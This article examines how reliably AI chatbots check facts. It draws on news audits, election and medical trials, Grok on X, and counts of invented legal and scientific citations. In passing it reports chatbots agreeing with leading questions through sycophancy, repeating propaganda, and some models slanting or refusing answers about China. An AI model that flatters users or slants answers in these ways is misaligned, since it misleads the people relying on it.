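When comparing chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than search results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's debunked fewer than half.

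The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though a search engine needed only one good link on the first page to pass. But Yandex may have raised the search engines' failure rate, because many of the stories were Russian. NPR also compared the chatbots with lists of links rather than with people who had read them. Some readers would choose the wrong link, and others would recognize a state outlet and look elsewhere.

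The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they handled doubtful sources rather than from avoiding them. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and allied accounts. Bad sources may still make answers worse, since Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in the answers where it failed.

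Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. The first objection partly applies to the overall debunking rate, which gives no credit for muddled answers. It applies less to the comparison with search, which counted only answers that didn't challenge the story at all. The second objection is a good reason not to treat the results as an error rate for ordinary questions, though rare questions can still matter a great deal to the people who ask them.

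### Fewer refusals, more falsehoods

NewsGuard has run a similar test regularly since 2024, and its best-known result looks much worse. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated a false claim in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024, while refusals fell to zero.

If the remaining answers all debunked the claim, correct answers became more common too:

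| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how much harm an error does. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones, as AA-Omniscience does, gives 33 for 2024 and 30 for 2025, which is almost no change. If a falsehood does more harm than a correction does good, the 2024 chatbots were safer. A refusal also has a downside because it leaves the reader's false belief uncorrected, as in NewsGuard's audit of Chinese chatbots.

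The last row of the table shows that falsehoods became more common even among the questions the chatbots answered, so the drop in refusals doesn't explain the whole increase. One possible cause is live web search, which NewsGuard blames. Another is that the 2024 chatbots declined the hardest questions and the 2025 ones got many of them wrong.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28% in January 2026, across 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims. NewsGuard tested the same 11 services again in May, but its announcement doesn't give an overall rate. The fall from 35% to 28% may not mean much, because the claims change with the news and each accounts for a tenth of the score, so one unusually convincing hoax can noticeably change the rate.

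### How the choice of questions drives the result

NewsGuard chooses claims that are false and spreading, so its rate measures how chatbots handle active hoaxes, not how often they are wrong in general. In 2025, public broadcasters asked chatbots ordinary questions about the news and found significant inaccuracies in 20% of the answers.

The wording of a question also affects how a model responds to a claim. A leading question encourages the model to agree with the user, a habit that preference training can strengthen. NewsGuard's 2025 audit of the Pravda network also included prompts written as if by a user who wanted to spread the claim. These prompts test whether a model will help a propagandist, and the neutral ones test whether it will mislead a reader, so an average across both doesn't show how often it does either.

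Another weakness of a test made up entirely of false claims is that a chatbot could get a perfect score by calling every claim false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. If those verdicts are roughly right, a chatbot that called everything false would be wrong about half of these posts.

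Professional fact-checkers also publish few confirmations. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations were "true". A model trained on those articles could treat a claim's appearance in a fact-check as a sign that it is false, and a test built from them could have the same bias. Tests should therefore include true claims that sound doubtful as well as false ones that sound plausible.

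### Questions about voting

Results can vary a lot within one subject, such as voting. In the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, the six models usually refuted false claims about elections when asked in English, but they had more trouble with plain questions about procedure. This may be because many articles refute a famous conspiracy theory, while a change to one state's rules on mail ballots may appear on only a few pages.

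The researchers asked every question in Spanish as well. Accuracy on the plain questions fell by 16% overall, and every model did worse:

| Model | Change in accuracy in Spanish |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −7% |
| Grok 4.3 | −10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Muse Spark (Meta) | More than −20% each |

The Spanish answers more often had the right basic fact but left out a condition or exception that the voter needed. De la Fuente and colleagues report that four of the six models failed to give accurate and complete answers to more than 40% of the Spanish prompts. An English-language test would have missed this problem, and the voters it affects may have fewer other sources.

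Scoring can affect results even more than language. In NewsBench, about 29% of answers on all subjects contained a false claim, averaged across the four models. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the share was nearly 36% for questions about elections, and that 90% of all the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is higher because an answer had to pass three tests instead of one.

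The error rate also depends on the task, because an answer with more facts has more chances of an error, as with the long answers in NewsBench. Wilkins reported error rates of up to 48% for voter guides, which have to get many facts right, whereas a question about a deadline needs only one or two.

States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to official election information less than half the time, so voters didn't always have an easy way to check the answers.

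Still, Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would otherwise spend hours reading official records. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots had become increasingly accurate. Velez warned that current tools probably favor more vocal candidates, and would prefer ones that draw on a verified database. ChatGPT and Google adopted something close to this approach for deadlines before the November election.

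### Asking the same question again

Most testers ask each question only once, so they can miss errors that a chatbot makes on one day but not the next. For the report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on public issues.

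Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Most of the errors were less obvious. Some chatbots gave old figures as current or missed a change of policy. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differed between its nations. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

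Full Fact (2026) got worse results in August, when it asked about fake content and false claims that were circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about it. This is compatible with the voter ID result, because voter ID has years of reliable coverage and a new fake image may have none. But the August results show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that models will use it.

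Small error rates add up over repeated tries. If a model had an independent 5% chance of error on each try, it would be right five times in a row only 77% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread, since a model may always fail some questions and never fail others.

Asking a model the same question twice can show that its answer is uncertain, because the two answers may differ. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better response. But two matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because reinforcement learning makes even wrong answers more uniform.

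### Grok and Community Notes on X

Chatbots now check claims in public as well as in private conversations. On X, anyone can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

X also has Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if the raters find it helpful. Wack and Warren compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check:

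| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30,390 answers recovered, to 36,675 requests | A visible note on 968 posts (3.3%) |
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
| Can it publicly confirm a true post? | Yes | No |

Volunteers wrote no note of any kind on 84.4% of the posts. This figure understates how useful Community Notes is, because the sample consists of posts that someone asked Grok about, and many of them were true and needed no correction. The posts with any note received about a third of all the likes, so the volunteers concentrated on popular posts. Even so, only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a visible note.

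Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent the note from appearing under the post. They wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than critical notes. A reader who doubts a true post can therefore get public confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

Grok's speed helps only if its answers are right, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study by Renault and colleagues, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure Grok did almost as well as a professional, but matching professionals is a low standard when they disagree this often. The result also can't show whether Grok made worse mistakes than they did when it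 disagreed with them. Grok-3 is now an old model, too.

Wack and Warren tested the 2026 verdicts against a second AI, Perplexity. Among the posts it could resolve, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, so Grok wasn't just accepting or rejecting every claim. But both systems may rely on the same web pages and so could share the same errors.

Images are harder to check than statements, especially in a war, when fakes appear before anyone has investigated them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's replies in the first days of the June 2025 war and found that it had trouble checking facts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.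 Only about 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's sample concerned whether an image or video was real, so a model could score well overall and still be seriously weak at this task.

Most of Grok's replies also gave readers little to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that the replies usually reach few people besides the person who asked. A Community Note takes hours and needs other volunteers' approval, but everyone who then sees the post can see the note.

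## What happens when people rely on the answers?

People who consult an accurate language model can still end up with a wrong answer. They have to describe the problem, recognize the right answer among several and notice a wrong one. In a University of Oxford trial, models tested alone identified a relevant illness in about 95% of test cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%.

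A simple formula separates the two kinds of accuracy:

person's accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of conversations in which the model gives that person the right answer, k is the share of those right answers that the person adopts, and c is how often the person gets it right when the model doesn't. Most benchmarks measure something close to a, under better conditions than a real conversation provides, and don't measure k or c.

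### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 British adults in autumn 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

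The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which can search the web) or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they thought relevant. Their answer was counted as correct if it included a condition from the doctors' list.

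| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

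The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the people using models succeeded, slightly under half of the control group did. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversations with participants than when they received the whole scenario, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those.

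Participants also often failed to adopt a correct suggestion. Since a was about 0.69 and overall success was below 0.345, k can't have been much above one half, even if nobody succeeded without the model's help. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

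Tests without people didn't reveal these problems. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results in each scenario were unrelated to those of the human participants. Expertise doesn't guarantee success either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

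The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also reading about symptoms instead of feeling them. The trial therefore can't establish how well people do with a current chatbot, but it shows that a chatbot's high score on a medical exam is poor evidence that people will do well with it.

### Believing a model's fact-checks

An older experiment shows what can happen when people receive a model's verdicts without asking for them. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each headline, some could click to see it, some saw fact-checks written by people, and some saw none.

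ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, called four false and expressed uncertainty about 13. Its fact-checks didn't improve people's discernment, measured as the share of true headlines they believed minus the share of false ones. Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points.

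The human fact-checks helped nearly entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT could provide little of this benefit because it confirmed so few of them. When it labeled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true. An honest "I don't know" can therefore mislead readers, even though it is better than a guess.

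Current chatbots, such as Grok on X, can search the web and confirm far more true claims. The overall result may therefore not apply to them, but a wrong verdict probably still has the same effect.

### When users do as well or better

Other trials had better results. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 1,147 people researched political issues such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and the searchers took 19.8. In a further trial, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no measurable difference to what people believed.

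The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the Oxford trial. A person who asks about immigration policy can learn from almost any accurate answer, but a patient has to report the right symptoms and then choose among several possible illnesses. The political issues had received years of news coverage, so the result may not hold for a new hoax.

The type of fact also matters. *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* (Simmich, 2025) reports a trial in which 97 Australians answered questions about health services using either Microsoft Copilot or Google. Average accuracy was similar (68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google), but Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. More of them named the right service for aged care applications (84% against 58%), and they listed more of the six eligibility rules for a travel allowance (4.7 against 3.4).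 Google users more often found a correct telephone number (79% against 64%), though that difference could be due to chance. The scoring somewhat favored Copilot, because its users wrote longer answers and lost no points for wrong details.

Models can also help people learn. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of learning aids based on language models. The average student who used one scored higher than about 70% of the students who didn't. However, the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low and expect results in new settings to range from clear harm to large benefit. In the trial described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who researched a subject with ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people who used a search engine, but the search engine users seemed to go into more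 depth.

### How much people check

People check chatbots' answers, but not always in a useful way. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet many still relied on the chatbot too much. Some of those who trusted it checked its answer by asking the same chatbot. Consulting more outside pages wasn't associated with more accurate answers. The paper attributes this partly to anchoring, in which participants who had already seen the chatbot's answer looked for sources that agreed with it.

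People also vary widely in how much they check. Among DeVerna and colleagues' participants who could choose whether to see fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. For news, CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) reports that people who use chatbots and AI summaries seem to prefer them to clicking on individual stories, even though they know the answers contain errors. None of these studies measured how often people open the cited pages in everyday use.

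### Invented cases in court

Public court records show what can happen when people rely on answers without checking them. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since collected 2,334 cases worldwide that involve hallucinated material.

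*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often can't get a lawyer. But Charlotin's list also includes lawyers, prosecutors and judges. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order after both the prosecutor and the trial judge had relied on invented cases. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Answers from specialized products need checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

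The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. The recent figures may still grow, though, because some cases seem to be added late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 in late December 2025. Adding the 1,390 cases logged for 2026 gives 2,102, which is more than 200 below the current total, so Charlotin has probably added that many older cases since.

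The database counts only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few judicial decisions where AI use was alleged. It misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. The count can't give an error rate without the number of filings in which people used AI.

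False descriptions of real cases are harder to spot than invented cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that a brief contained made-up quotations. The corrected version removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Anyone who had checked only whether the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong. Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally.

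### Invented references in scientific papers

Two large counts of invented references in scientific papers appeared in May 2026, and they differ greatly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Typing errors and gaps in databases have always made some titles impossible to find, so the researchers treated the share of missing titles before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

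The other count, published in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 invented references in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Both counts include PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 invented references there in August 2025 alone, about twice as many as the *Lancet* team found in more than three years.

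The methods explain much of this difference. The *Lancet* team looked for individual fakes and, as Practical Neurology notes, excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number given to each paper in that index. An invented paper has no such number of its own, so this rule probably excluded many of the fakes. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fake, but didn't estimate how many fakes it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is broader, but it can't identify which references are invented, and it would be too high if real references had also become harder to match.

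Zhao and colleagues also found that most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, so the problem isn't limited to a few worthless papers. Existing checks miss most invented references. About 79% got past the moderators of arXiv, a preprint server, and 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints were still there in the published version.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover model comments, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Publishers have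 done less about papers already in print. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected. The team wants journals to check references automatically before peer review.

Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. The tools almost never invented a paper, because ordinary software checks that each one exists. They could still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, which that check wouldn't catch.

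### A way of working

These findings suggest several habits for anyone who uses a model to find or check facts.

1. Describe the whole situation and ask an open question. Many participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, and some asked narrow questions such as whether stress could be the cause. Asking the model what else it needs to know may help, although the trial didn't test this.
2. Ask for sources, and open the ones that carry the conclusion. Find the passage that supports the claim, because a working link to a page on the right subject often doesn't support it. In a court filing or a paper, read the cited case or article itself.
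3. Ask the model to look at the evidence again, preferably in a new conversation and without suggesting an answer. HealthDay (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT alternated between "true" and "false" when asked about the same scientific claim. A changed answer is a good reason to look further, but an unchanged one is only weak reassurance.
4. Ask another developer's model. This works especially well for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. Agreement means less on a political judgment, because models from different companies often give similar answers.
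5. Where politics or censorship may matter, also ask in another language and choose a model from another country. Current models describe China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English, and Chinese models often refuse requests about China that they accept about other places. Comparing the answers can reveal a slant, but it doesn't show which answer is right. For a practical question such as a voting rule, the language of the official source is usually the better choice.
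6. Don't treat a refusal or a missing topic as evidence that nothing exists. A filter that blocks every question on a subject does so whether or not there is anything to find, so its refusal says nothing either way.

An omission is slightly more informative than a refusal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has had a safety scandal, and that a model leaves real scandals out of its answers 60% of the time. If the answer doesn't mention a scandal, the chance that there was one falls only to 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 37.5%, which is how often someone who took the answer as proof of a clean record would be wrong.

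### Fifty claims and time to check five

Suppose a charity asks a deep research system whether to fund a tutoring program, and the report recommends funding it. The report makes 50 claims, but the recommendation depends on only five:

- the program raised test scores by a certain amount in its main trial
- the pupils in that trial resembled those the charity serves
- a later trial found a similar effect
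- the program costs what the report says it costs
- the provider still offers it in the charity's area

The other 45 claims cover matters such as the history of tutoring and the number of schools in the region. A reader can quickly tell the two groups apart by asking whether the charity would decide differently if the claim were false.

Checking a claim properly might take six minutes, so the charity could check five claims in half an hour, while all 50 would take five hours. The table shows the chance that at least one of the five important claims still lacks support after the checking. It assumes that errors are independent and that checking a claim always reveals any error in it. The 11% rate is roughly what Xu and colleagues found for Google's AI Overviews, and the 52% rate comes from Onweller and colleagues' findings on GPT-5.4's research reports.

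| What the charity checks | Time | If 11% of claims lack support | If 52% of claims lack support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 44% | 97% |
| Five claims chosen at random | 30 minutes | 41% | 96% |
| The five that carry the conclusion | 30 minutes | 0% | 0% |
| All 50 | 5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Random checks barely help the decision because the five claims chosen include, on average, only 0.5 important ones. They can still give a rough idea of how well supported the report is. Real checks are also imperfect. If the charity missed one in five unsupported claims, the 0% in the 11% column would rise to about 11%, still far below the 41% for random checks.

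An unsupported claim may still be true, so a failed check is a reason to look for a better source before rejecting the recommendation. Even checking all 50 claims won't reveal a trial that the report left out. If the charity has another ten minutes, searching for evidence that the program failed somewhere would be more useful than checking a sixth claim.
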